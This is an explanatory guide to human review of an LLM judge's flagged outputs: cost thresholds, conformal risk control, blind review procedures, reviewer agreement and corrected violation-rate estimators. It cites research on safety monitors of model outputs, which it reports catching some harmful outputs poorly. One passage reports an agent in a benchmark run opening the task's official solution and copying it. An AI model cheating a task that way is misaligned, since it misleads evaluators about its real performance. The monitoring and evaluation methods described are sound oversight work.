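Suppose a review costs $4, a missed violation costs $200 and reviewers detect 80 percent of violations. The cut-off is 4 ÷ (200 × 0.8), or 2.5 percent. If a missed violation costs $5,000, the cut-off drops to 0.1 percent.

With a loss of $200, the threshold of 0.05 is too high for the invented batch. Reading the 450 outputs with one flag would cost $1,800, and reviewers would detect about 232 of the 290 violations, avoiding losses of $46,400. Skipping one-flag outputs saves money only if a missed violation costs less than about $8. Any threshold implies a break-even loss like this, and calculating it is a useful check when people can't agree on *L* in advance.

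Critical flags need their own trigger because their cut-off is lower. At a loss of $5,000, a critical flag is worth reading even if only one in 500 is correct. The same cut-off applies to outputs without flags. If the judge missed a critical violation in more than one in 1,000 of them, reading all 9,400 for $37,600 would cost less than leaving them unread. In that case, an evaluator should look for a better judge for the critical criteria before hiring more reviewers.

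The formula assumes that detecting a violation prevents the whole loss. That is reasonable when reviewers read an answer before it reaches the user. If the user has already acted on the answer, review can only prevent later losses. If the outputs come from a test and no user sees them, the loss comes from believing that the system is safer than it is. The formula also leaves out the harm from rejecting good outputs, which may matter if users are waiting for them.

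### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule uses the probability of a violation, but a risk score is not a probability. An output with one flag has a risk score of 0.034 and a 64 percent chance of containing a violation. If a missed violation costs $100, the cut-off is 5 percent. An evaluator who compared the score directly with this cut-off would skip every one-flag output, because 0.034 is below 0.05.

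The evaluator must therefore replace each score with the confirmed rate among outputs that had that score. The table for the invented batch already does this for the share of criteria flagged. A weighted score can take many values, so the evaluator has to group outputs with similar scores into bands. If a band has a lower confirmed rate than the band just below it, the evaluator should merge the two, unless there is enough data to show that the difference is real, which would mean the weights are wrong.

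Critical and minor flags need separate rates, even when they produce the same score, because the two groups can have very different shares of false flags and have different losses.

These rates are estimates, so the confirmed rate of 92 percent for the 50 outputs with three or more flags could plausibly be anywhere from 81 to 97 percent. This uncertainty doesn't change the review decision because the whole range is far above the cut-off. Uncertainty can change the decision for outputs without flags, whose rate is often close to the cut-off. The rates also apply only to one judge, one rubric and one kind of output, so the evaluator has to measure them again when any of these changes.

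### When there are too few reviewers

With a loss of $200, the cost rule sends all 600 flagged outputs to review. Adding the 20 disagreements and a random draw of 80 unflagged outputs brings the total to 700. If reviewers have time for only 400, the evaluator should rank outputs by the expected loss that a dollar of review avoids:

priority = *p* × *L* × *d* ÷ *C*

If half of the critical flags are correct, each dollar spent reviewing them avoids an expected loss of $500 (0.5 × 5,000 × 0.8 ÷ 4). The figure is about $34 for outputs with two minor flags and about $26 for outputs with one. Outputs that take longer to read have a higher *C*, so they move down the list.

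A random unflagged output ranks last. If 1 percent of these outputs contain an ordinary violation, a dollar spent reviewing them avoids only 40 cents of loss. Reviewers who followed this ranking would never draw a random sample, so the evaluator has to set aside time for one in advance. The sample provides information about outputs that would otherwise go unread.

In this example, the 80 random outputs, the 30 with critical flags, the 20 disagreements and the other 144 with two or more flags take up 274 reviews. The remaining 126 reviews go to the 426 outputs with one minor flag. Choosing these 126 outputs at random lets the evaluator estimate how many of the 300 left over are violations. If reviewers confirm close to 64 percent of the sample, the estimate would be about 190. The results should list those 300 as flagged but unread, since counting them as clean would make the system look safer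 only because reviewers ran out of time.

Raising the threshold until reviewers can handle the load would select many of the same outputs, but it would hide the shortage of reviewing time. The 190 violations left unread would cost $38,000, while reading the last 300 outputs would cost $1,200, so there is a strong case for more reviewing time.

### Setting a limit with conformal risk control

Sometimes nobody can credibly estimate the harm from a missed violation, but the organisation can say how many it would tolerate. Conformal risk control turns such a limit into a threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) and used it to limit, for example, the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses.

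For human review, the method works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of *n* outputs, marking whether each contains a violation. They must read the unflagged outputs as well as the flagged ones.
2. The evaluator chooses a limit for the share of all outputs that contain a violation and go unreviewed.
3. For each possible threshold, the evaluator counts the violating outputs in the sample that would have gone unreviewed. These are the missed outputs.
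4. The evaluator picks the highest threshold that satisfies this condition:

(missed outputs + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

With 499 labelled outputs and a limit of 5 percent, the number of missed violations plus one can be at most 25, so at most 24 violations can be missed. The table shows an invented sample of 499 outputs, 77 of which contain a violation.

| Outputs sent to review | Number reviewed | Violating outputs missed | (Missed + 1) ÷ 500 |
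|---|---|---|---|
| All | 499 | 0 | 0.2% |
| One flag or more | 110 | 9 | 2.0% |
| Two flags or more | 70 | 22 | 4.6% |
| Three flags or more | 30 | 49 | 10.0% |
| None | 0 | 77 | 15.6% |

The evaluator would send outputs with two or more flags to review, because a threshold of three flags exceeds the limit.

The added 1 stands for the next output, which has no label yet. The method counts it as the worst case, a violation that goes unreviewed. If the 499 labelled outputs and the next one come from the same source in random order, each of the 500 is equally likely to arrive last. A threshold that misses violations in at most 25 of the 500 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of missing a violation in the next output. Counting the unlabelled output as a miss can make the threshold stricter than it would be if all 500 labels were known, but never looser.

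This argument works only if reviewing more outputs can never increase the quantity being limited. Unreviewed violations as a share of all outputs meet this condition, but unreviewed violations as a share of unreviewed outputs do not. Reviewing a clean output shrinks the unreviewed group without removing a violation, which can raise the second share. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the formula can fail badly without this condition.

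### What the limit does not promise

A limit of 5 percent can require no human review. In the batch of 10,000, 420 flagged outputs contain a violation, which is 4.2 percent. If the judge missed violations in fewer than 80 others, the total is below 5 percent without any review. The limit should be well below the system's violation rate to have any effect.

Another option is to limit the share of violating outputs that go unreviewed, by applying the same formula only to the labelled outputs with a violation. In the sample of 499, 77 outputs have a violation, and a 10 percent limit would allow at most 6 of them to go unreviewed. But the judge raised no flag on 9 of the 77, so the only way to meet the limit would be to review every output.

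The guarantee also holds only on average. If many evaluators each labelled their own sample and set their own threshold, the average share of missed outputs would be within the limit, but some evaluators would exceed it. In the tumour example, the limit was 10 percent and the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

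*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this guarantee with a stronger one that holds for all but a small share of samples, such as 5 percent. It recommends the stronger guarantee when a single violation would do serious harm and there are enough labelled examples. The stronger guarantee requires a stricter threshold. With 499 outputs and a limit of 5 percent, a standard exact bound allows only 16 missed outputs instead of 24. In the invented sample, reviewers would then have to read all 110 outputs with at least one flag, instead of 70.

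Rare critical violations get no special protection. The 24 outputs whose only flag is critical make up 0.24 percent of the batch, so reviewers could leave all of them unread without exceeding a limit of 5 percent, or even 1 percent. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of the actions AI agents take through software tools, addresses a similar problem by giving each type of data field its own threshold and limit. Types that cannot support a separate guarantee share a threshold in a high-risk group.

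Separate limits need far more labelled data when the tolerable rate is low. To limit missed critical violations to 0.1 percent of outputs, an evaluator needs at least 999 labelled outputs, even if the threshold misses no critical violations in that sample. Sending every output the judge flags as critical to a person is simpler and needs no calibration, but it can still miss critical violations that the judge doesn't flag.

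### Uses with language-model judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) made early use of a related guarantee. Its system accepts a cheap judge model's verdict only when the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80 percent agreement with people, the system guaranteed more than 80 percent agreement while deciding almost 80 percent of the cases.

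*Taming Variability* (2025) applies conformal risk control to a judge's score and compares the result with fixed cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.99. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), the judge picks the better of two replies only when it is confident, and can leave the other pairs to a person.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search before human review. A judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is too uncertain, it searches and tries again, and if it is still uncertain, the case is marked for a person. With a tolerated error rate of 20 percent, one judge settled about 45 percent of cases on a set of trivia questions without searching. The experiment did not include human review of the marked cases, so it does not show how well people would have handled them.

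Badshah and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a pair of uncertainty thresholds fixed in advance, but in practice they search many pairs and keep the one that accepts the most verdicts. Searching makes it more likely that the chosen pair looks good by luck, so they also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. An evaluator who tries several scoring formulas on the same labelled sample runs the same risk, and should set the final threshold on outputs that were not used to choose the formula.

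The results of Schirmer and colleagues show that a monitor can limit false alarms and still miss many harmful outputs, depending on the score it uses. Their monitor stops a model's output when a safety score falls below a threshold calibrated to limit false alarms. False alarms stayed within the limit on both sets of harmful content. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the study, reports that with a false alarm limit of 20 percent, the monitor caught almost 99.5 percent of harmful outputs on one set, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, but 32 percent on the other, where it had not.

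All these methods assume that new outputs resemble the labelled ones. A new version of the system, a change in what users ask or an update to the judge can break this assumption, and the formula does not detect this. After any such change, the evaluator should label a fresh random sample and recalculate the threshold. Between changes, the evaluator can use the random draw from each batch to check the threshold. If the draws repeatedly contain more unreviewed violations than the limit allows, the threshold is out of date.

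## How reviewers check flagged outputs

When a trigger sends an output to a reviewer, the reviewer must decide whether it contains a violation. If the review form shows the judge's verdict first, agreeing is the easiest response, and the reviewer may repeat the judge's mistakes instead of catching them. Reviewers should therefore decide once before seeing the verdict and again after seeing it.

### Two decisions for each flag

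The procedure has four steps:

1. The reviewer reads the output, its context and the criterion. The form hides the judge's verdict, the trigger and the name of the system.
2. The reviewer records a verdict and quotes the words that support it.
3. The form shows the judge's verdict, quotation and explanation.
4. The reviewer keeps or changes the verdict and gives a reason for any change. The form saves both decisions.

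A reviewer's first decision records what they find without help. The second lets them use evidence they overlooked, which matters most for long outputs. If a reviewer often changes the first decision to match the judge, the evaluator should read some of those cases to check whether the evidence justified the change.

Reviewers need to know what the system was supposed to do. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language-model scanners to search records of agent runs for benchmark faults, such as broken tools or leaked answers. Human reviewers confirmed only 9 of the 55 tool-failure flags that one scanner raised. Some scanner flags concerned missing software packages on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, where installing the packages is part of the task. A reviewer who saw the run without a description of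 the benchmark could also easily mistake the missing packages for a fault.

Omissions need different evidence because there are no words to quote. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on clinical notes that AI tools might write from a recorded consultation, pairing each flawed note with a correct version. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

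A method that listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note did better, though it still flagged only 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission. Each flag names the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. A reviewer can check for a named fact much faster than they can check whether anything at all is missing. The reviewer should get the transcript in the first step and the name of the missing fact in the third.

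Critical flags should go to two reviewers who work separately. A third person, the adjudicator, decides any case on which they disagree. The second review costs little compared with the losses it can prevent. In the invented batch from the previous section, 30 outputs had a critical flag, each review cost $4, and a missed critical violation cost $5,000. A second review of all 30 costs $120. Suppose half of these outputs contain a violation and each reviewer independently detects 80 percent of the violations. The first reviewer misses 3 of the 15, and the second finds 2.4 of those on average. If the adjudicator agrees that these are violations, the second review avoids an average of $12,000 in losses.

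### Six verdicts instead of two

A reviewer needs more choices than "yes" and "no". The table lists six verdicts, each with an example from a chatbot for caregivers and an invented count out of 100 flags.

| Verdict | Example | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The judge flagged a wrong dose, and the answer doubles the prescribed dose. | 55 |
| Confirmed at another severity | The judge flagged a missing warning as critical. The warning is missing, but it concerns mild drowsiness. | 10 |
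| A different violation | The judge flagged a wrong dose. The dose is right, but the answer confuses two drugs. | 15 |
| False positive | The dose is right, and the reviewer finds no other violation. | 12 |
| Criterion unclear | The daily total is right, but the answer divides it into different doses. The criterion doesn't say whether this counts. | 5 |
| Cannot tell | The right dose depends on a prescription that the reviewer cannot see. | 3 |

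If the form asked only whether the judge was right, a strict reviewer would say "yes" to the 55 flags that were correct in every detail, while a lenient one would say "yes" to the 80 flags where the output contained a violation. The judge's precision would be 55 percent or 80 percent depending on the reviewer, even though both reviewers found the same things in the outputs.

With six verdicts, the evaluator can report that 65 flags identified the right failure, 80 outputs contained a violation and 8 cases remain unsettled. Different verdicts also call for different fixes. A judge that often raises false positives may need a better prompt, an unclear criterion needs a written ruling, and "cannot tell" means someone has to find the missing context. Each verdict affects the reported violation rate differently, so a form that merges them loses information the evaluator will need later.

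Reviewers should choose "cannot tell" only when they can name what is missing. Otherwise they can use it to avoid hard cases. If they choose "criterion unclear", they should add a sentence describing the two possible readings. Mohl and colleagues give an example from a test of hacking skills, where an agent used a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data. Neither the scanners nor the human reviewer could determine whether this was a leaked answer or fair use of public knowledge. More careful reading would not have settled the question, because the rubric did not cover it.

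### Real errors that look like false positives

Selvam and Ghosh (2026) show in *Eval-Pair Matrix* how much the "different violation" verdict can matter. They studied systems that answer questions from supplied passages. For each of 300 questions, a language model changed one fact in the passages, such as changing a 48 percent rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35 percent. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

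A separate automatic label recorded whether each answer repeated the planted error. On the 275 questions that passed all quality checks, the judges raised 1,139 flags on answers that repeated the error and 209 on answers that did not, counting each judge's flag separately. Treating the 209 as false positives gives a precision of 84 percent.

However, the judges' task was to flag any factual error, and the automatic label covered only the planted error. A human reviewer checked 25 of the apparent false positives and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22 cases the answer contained another real error, in 2 the automatic label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. One answer, for example, did not contain the planted error about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the agency with an accounting rule that the passages attributed to a different body. If the review form had covered only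 the planted error, the reviewer would have rejected all 22 flags that caught other errors.

These judges may still raise false alarms. Finding none in 25 cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 12 percent even in a random sample, and Selvam and Ghosh chose the cases to cover different kinds of answer. One person reviewed them, using a form that asked whether the judge's decision was correct, so the judge's verdict could have influenced the reviewer. Many of the 209 flags concerned answers that declined to respond or reported conflicting evidence, and a more lenient reading of the passages would not count all of these as errors.

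The same review also found that three of nine apparent misses were not misses, because the answer had not repeated the planted error, and that one of 23 apparently correct flags had the right verdict for the wrong reason. A reviewer would record that last case as "a different violation" if the output had another fault. The flag was useful, but the judge's explanation would show that its reasoning needs attention.

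### False positives with a common cause

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found that their AI judge's mistakes came mostly from one type of evidence. They trained a language model on about 378,000 real clinical notes and tested whether it would reveal patients' sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV or depression. They prompted the model with details that might appear in an appointment reminder, and it generated a clinical note. As the judge, GPT-5 decided whether each note disclosed the diagnosis, and it quoted its evidence.

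One of the researchers then labelled 300 randomly chosen notes, 50 for each of six diagnoses, without seeing the judge's labels. The judge had flagged 51 of these notes as containing a disclosure, but the researcher found none in 19 of them (37 percent). The judge had flagged all 32 notes in which the researcher found a disclosure, although with so few cases its true miss rate could be as high as 9 percent.

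The judge's quotations made it possible to find the cause:

| Evidence the judge quoted | Positive verdicts | Rejected by the researcher | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 18 | 15 | 17% |
| Diagnosis or medication named | 33 | 4 | 88% |
| All | 51 | 19 | 63% |

A note can mention poor sleep and low mood without revealing that the patient has depression. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore had a person check every positive label in the study that rested on symptoms alone. The reviewer reversed 890 of 1,084 labels on generated notes (82 percent), almost the same share as in the blind sample. The reviewer also reversed 118 of 186 labels that served as the study's correct answers, so the judge's mistakes had affected those answers too. The form for this second check let the reviewer mark a case as "unsure, needs a second reader".

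The judge's instructions explain much of the disagreement. They defined symptoms attributed to the patient as a disclosure, while the researcher counted a disclosure only if the note asserted the diagnosis. On many of the 15 rejected notes, the judge may have correctly applied a criterion that was too broad. A yes/no form would record 15 judge errors. With the longer list of options, a reviewer could mark the first few as "criterion unclear", and someone could fix the definition before the judge applied it to thousands of notes.

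If the judge has to quote its evidence, the evaluator can easily sort false positives by the type of evidence. The evaluator can compare precision across these types, as in the table above, or across criteria, topics and output lengths. A large difference often shows which group of flags needs a complete check and which groups can be sampled.

### Disagreements about severity

A reviewer can agree with a judge that a failure matters but disagree about how much. Fox and colleagues' method graded each fact in a consultation as critical, supporting or peripheral, and flagged a note if it appeared to lack a critical fact. A physician co-author regraded ten of the facts behind these flags without seeing the original grades, and called only one critical. After discussing the cases with the grades visible, the physician called six critical and judged all ten clinically material.

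The verdict "confirmed at another severity" lets reviewers distinguish false alarms from important facts that were graded too severely. In the blind review, the method mainly made the second kind of error. If the form had asked only whether each fact was critical, it would have recorded nine rejections out of ten, and a reader could have concluded that the method raises mostly false alarms.

The change from one to six is hard to interpret. Fox and colleagues attribute half of the gap to context that the reviewer had not weighed in the quick blind pass, which is a good reason to allow a second decision. But a reviewer may also move towards a higher grade simply because they saw it. Ten cases and one reviewer are too few to separate the two effects. Saving both decisions at least lets readers see that the result depends on which one the evaluator uses.

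Written definitions of each grade reduce such disagreements. Two language models that graded facts without definitions had a kappa (a measure of agreement explained below) of only 0.18. Another pair with a written rubric reached 0.66, but it graded different facts, so the rubric may not account for the whole improvement. When the physician graded a separate set of 20 facts blind, 14 grades matched the benchmark's and the other six were one step away. Reviewers should therefore record the severity they would give, so that the evaluator can tell a one-step difference from a serious dispute.

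### How reviewers go wrong

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did better but still got fewer than half of the cases right.

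The study of flawed benchmarks offers weaker evidence on the same point. Mohl and colleagues had five reviewers make 770 assessments of one set of runs without seeing the scanners' output, and 742 assessments of another set with it. The team discussed ambiguous cases in both sets. Agreement between scanner and reviewers was higher on the second set in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two scanners and four types of flaw. For one scanner's flags on unclear answer formats, a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily was 0.19 on the first set and 0.74 on the second.

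Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the sets. The two sets came largely from different benchmarks, and the second had a higher share of flagged runs. Mohl and colleagues did not design the comparison to test for anchoring. An evaluator could do that by showing reviewers the judge's verdict from the start on a randomly chosen half of the flags. If reviewers confirm many more flags in that half, the verdict is influencing them.

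Showing reviewers the scanners' output also had benefits, since Mohl and colleagues report that the scanners found some faults reviewers would have struggled to find alone. In one run, a scanner cited the 69th message, in which the agent opened the official solution to its programming task. The agent later copied the solution, including the comments. A tired reader could miss that message, but anyone who knows where to look can verify it. The procedure therefore delays the judge's evidence instead of withholding it.

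Fox and colleagues' physician also reviewed some items with the study's answer shown and others with it hidden, in a session that covered 70 items. The form stated the study's conclusion on 24 items, and the physician endorsed all 24. The paper describes this as "a clinician checking and not objecting", which is weaker support than 24 independent decisions would be. The form hid the study's answer on the 20 severity grades, and the physician gave the same grade as the study on 14 of them. Because the tasks were different, this is only weak evidence that seeing the answer anchored the physician's judgment.

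Reviewers are also more likely to miss violations when violations are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading text is not the same as searching images, but violations are also rare in the audit sample. A reviewer who has read 60 clean outputs in a row expects the next one to be clean too, and may stop looking closely. In a queue of flagged outputs, most flags are correct, and expecting a violation can lead a reviewer to confirm false flags.

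Long sessions also tire reviewers. The physician's 70 items took 58 minutes, or about 50 seconds each, which leaves little time for a long clinical note. Fatigue can create false differences between systems. If reviewers read System A's outputs in the morning and System B's in the afternoon, B may appear safer only because the reviewers were tired. Mixing the two systems' outputs in random order spreads the effect across both.

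Reviewers can miss most violations. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The cost rule in the previous section used a detection rate of 80 percent. At 30 percent, the minimum probability of a violation needed to justify a $4 review would rise from 2.5 to 6.7 percent. Reviewers who receive a judge's quotation may do much better than the physicians, but an evaluator has to measure this.

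### Adding unflagged and known cases

Mixing other cases into the queue of flagged outputs keeps reviewers attentive and makes it possible to measure their errors. Unflagged outputs stop reviewers from assuming that everything they read has a fault. Cases for which several people have already established the correct verdict show how often reviewers are wrong.

*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) checked automatic labels by putting flagged and unflagged cases in the same review queue. Its method looked for combinations of facts about a patient that strongly affected which diagnosis a model preferred. It flagged some combinations as suspicious, such as one in which the absence of recent travel made an asthma attack seem more likely. Five medical reviewers independently assessed 130 combinations, including 20 flagged as suspicious, without knowing the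 category or which model had produced the result.

All five reviewers agreed on 77 percent of the cases, and the team settled the rest by adjudication. In the final verdicts, 11 of the 20 suspicious combinations were invalid and 9 were medically reasonable. Of the other 110, none were invalid and 8 were questionable. Reviewers who saw only the 20 suspicious cases would have known what to expect. Because "questionable" was an allowed verdict, the eight doubtful cases did not have to be counted as invalid or reasonable.

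The form must not reveal which outputs are flagged. If reviewers answer one question about a flagged output and 29 about an unflagged one, they will soon notice the difference. The evaluator can instead ask about the flagged criterion and a few that the judge passed, and ask the same number of questions about most other outputs. Outputs in the audit sample need all 29 questions, so some flagged outputs should also get the full list.

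In the earlier example, reviewers had time for 400 outputs, and 300 had flags. The evaluator could replace 40 of the outputs with one minor flag with known cases, 20 containing a violation and 20 clean. Good sources include adjudicated outputs from earlier batches and copies of clean outputs with one planted fault. Some of the violations should be ones the judge missed, since those it caught may also be easier for people. Known cases must look like the rest of the queue, and no reviewer should see the same one twice. Verdicts on known cases do not count towards the system's results.

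Suppose reviewers find 16 of the 20 known violations. Their estimated detection rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. After five batches with the same result, the total would be 80 out of 100, and the range would narrow to 71 to 87 percent. The measured rate can replace the assumed 80 percent in the cost rule. Comparing the first and last hour of each session would show whether detection falls as reviewers get tired.

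The evaluator can also measure anchoring with known clean outputs that the judge once flagged by mistake. For example, a reviewer might correctly reject 18 of 20 such flags at first, but only 13 after reading the judge's explanation, which means the explanation led the reviewer to abandon five correct decisions. If this happens often, the evaluator should require reviewers to quote a specific passage from the output whenever they change a verdict, and should send changed verdicts on critical criteria to the adjudicator.

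### Measuring agreement between reviewers

When two reviewers read the same flags, their raw agreement can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose they review 100 flags, with "confirm" and "reject" as the only verdicts for simplicity:

| | Second reviewer confirms | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer confirms | 60 | 10 |
| First reviewer rejects | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each reviewer confirms 70 percent of the flags, so they would often agree even if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Both would confirm 49 percent of the flags (0.7 × 0.7) and both would reject 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), which gives 58 percent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers get from chance towards perfect agreement:

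kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. They achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. With only 100 flags, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.34 to 0.71.

The set of labels reviewers can choose from can affect raw agreement more than kappa. In the privacy study, the researcher and the judge agreed on 85 percent of the 300 notes, with a kappa of 0.72. Their labels distinguished notes that denied the diagnosis from notes that did not mention it, and 26 of the 45 disagreements concerned only this distinction. Merging these two labels, so that reviewers decide only whether a note disclosed the diagnosis, raises agreement to 94 percent. Kappa rises only to 0.74, because chance agreement is also higher when there are two labels and most notes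 disclose nothing.

Kappa can also be low when reviewers agree on most flags. Suppose both reviewers confirm 80 of 100 flags, and each alone confirms 10 of the other 20. They again agree on 80 percent, but chance agreement is now 82 percent, so kappa is −0.11. This can easily happen when the judge is accurate, because few of its flags are false. Reporting the four counts alongside kappa lets readers see why it is low.

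The evaluator should calculate kappa from the decisions reviewers make before they read the judge's explanation. Two reviewers who read the same explanation may both defer to it, which raises their agreement without making either more accurate. A high kappa also cannot replace checking reviewers against cases with known answers, because reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong answer.

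It also helps to calculate agreement for each criterion. If 16 of the 20 splits in the table concern the question about hedging, the wording of that question probably needs a ruling, and replacing a reviewer is unlikely to help. If the splits are spread evenly across criteria and one reviewer does much worse on the known cases, that reviewer needs more training or shorter sessions.

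## Correcting violation rates for judge errors

An estimate of a system's violation rate will usually be too low if it counts only the flagged outputs that reviewers confirmed as violations, because it leaves out every violation the judge missed. To correct it, people also have to read some outputs that the judge did not flag.

### Why deleting false positives is not enough

In the invented batch of 10,000 outputs, the judge flagged 600 and reviewers confirmed violations in 420 of them. Removing the 180 false positives lowers the measured violation rate from 6.0 to 4.2 percent. But this counts the 9,400 unflagged outputs as clean, although nobody has read them. Reviewing only flagged outputs can lower the measured rate but never raise it, even if the judge missed many violations.

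An audit sample makes it possible to estimate the misses. Suppose people read 500 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and find violations in 10, or 2 percent. Applying that share to all 9,400 gives about 188 missed violations:

estimated violating outputs = confirmed + unflagged × (violations in audit sample ÷ size of audit sample)

= 420 + 9,400 × (10 ÷ 500) = 608

The estimated rate is 6.1 percent. The judge's uncorrected rate of 6.0 percent was almost right because its 180 false positives nearly cancelled out its roughly 188 misses. Deleting only the false positives made the rate less accurate.

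The estimate is uncertain because it rests on ten violations, each representing about 19 outputs in the batch. The usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of 4.9 to 7.2 percent, and the Wilson interval runs from 5.2 to 7.6 percent. Neither includes 4.2 percent. Both intervals assume that the reviewers were right. If the reviewers missed a fifth of the violations in the outputs they read, the true rate would be about 7.6 percent.

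The bias can also change which of two systems looks safer. In the table, System A produced the batch above, and System B is a second invented system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs graded | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 600 (6.0%) | 500 (5.0%) |
| Confirmed | 420 (4.2%) | 400 (4.0%) |
| Violations in an audit sample of 500 | 10 | 20 |
| Estimated misses | 188 | 380 |
| Estimated violation rate | 6.1% (4.9–7.2%) | 7.8% (6.2–9.4%) |

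System B has the lower confirmed rate, and 80 percent of its flags are correct, compared with 70 percent for System A. But the judge misses about twice as many violations from System B as from System A, which puts System B's estimated rate at 7.8 percent.

It is still unclear which system is safer. The gap between their violation rates is 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.0, so System B could be anywhere from 0.3 points better to 3.7 points worse. If audit samples of 1,000 outputs per system found violations at the same rates, the margin would shrink to 1.4 points, enough to conclude that System A is safer. At $4 per review, the extra 1,000 reviews would cost $4,000.

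### The Rogan-Gladen correction

When there is no time to review a new batch, an evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity from an earlier test can still estimate the batch's violation rate from its flagged rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for this in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Let *v* be the true violation rate. The judge correctly flags a share of outputs equal to sensitivity × *v*, and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − *v*). Together these make up the flagged rate:

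flagged rate = sensitivity × *v* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *v*)

Solving for *v* gives the correction:

*v* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For System A, the judge caught 420 of an estimated 608 violating outputs, a sensitivity of 69.1 percent. It left 9,212 of an estimated 9,392 clean outputs unflagged, a specificity of 98.1 percent. The formula gives (0.060 + 0.981 − 1) ÷ (0.691 + 0.981 − 1), or 0.041 ÷ 0.672, which is 6.1 percent. The match with the earlier estimate confirms the algebra but is not independent evidence, because both calculations use the same data.

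When violations are uncommon, a small error in the estimated specificity has a large effect on the corrected violation rate. If System A's specificity were 97 percent, the formula would give a violation rate of 4.5 percent, and if it were 99 percent, 7.3 percent. If it were below 94 percent, the judge's false positive rate would exceed the flagged rate and the result would be negative. Labelling 500 random outputs from this batch would estimate the specificity only to within about 1.2 points, so any violation rate from 4.5 to 7.3 percent would remain plausible.

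### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of all outputs, flagged and unflagged. The evaluator measures how far the judge's rate is from theirs on that sample and subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on the other outputs:

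PPI estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled outputs − (judge's rate on labelled outputs − people's rate on labelled outputs)

Suppose people labeled 500 random outputs from System A. The judge flagged 36 of them (7.2 percent), but 11 of those flags were false and it missed 9 outputs with violations. People found violations in 34 (6.8 percent), so the judge's rate was 0.4 percentage points too high. The judge flagged 564 of the other 9,500 outputs (5.9 percent), and subtracting 0.4 points gives a PPI estimate of 5.5 percent.

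A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

PPI++ estimate = people's rate on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's rate on labelled outputs)

With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ at 1 it is the same as PPI. To find the best value, the evaluator subtracts the violation rate among unflagged outputs from the rate among flagged ones, then multiplies the difference by the share of outputs that have no human label. Here that is (25 ÷ 36 − 9 ÷ 464) × 0.95, or 0.64. The human-labeled sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged outputs than the rest of the batch, so PPI++ lowers the 6.8 percent rate found by human reviewers to 6.0 percent. If violations were equally common in flagged and unflagged outputs, λ would be 0 because the flags would carry no information about violations.

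### How precise each method is

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method when the labelled outputs are a random sample. Applying their formulas to System A, with 500 labelled outputs and 9,500 graded only by the judge, gives these 95 percent margins:

| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 |
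| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.4 |
| PPI | ±1.7 |
| PPI++ | ±1.6 |

In this example, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. It estimates sensitivity from only about 30 violations, and dividing by 0.672 magnifies the errors in both rates. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also show that for yes/no labels, no other standard method beats PPI++ with the best λ.

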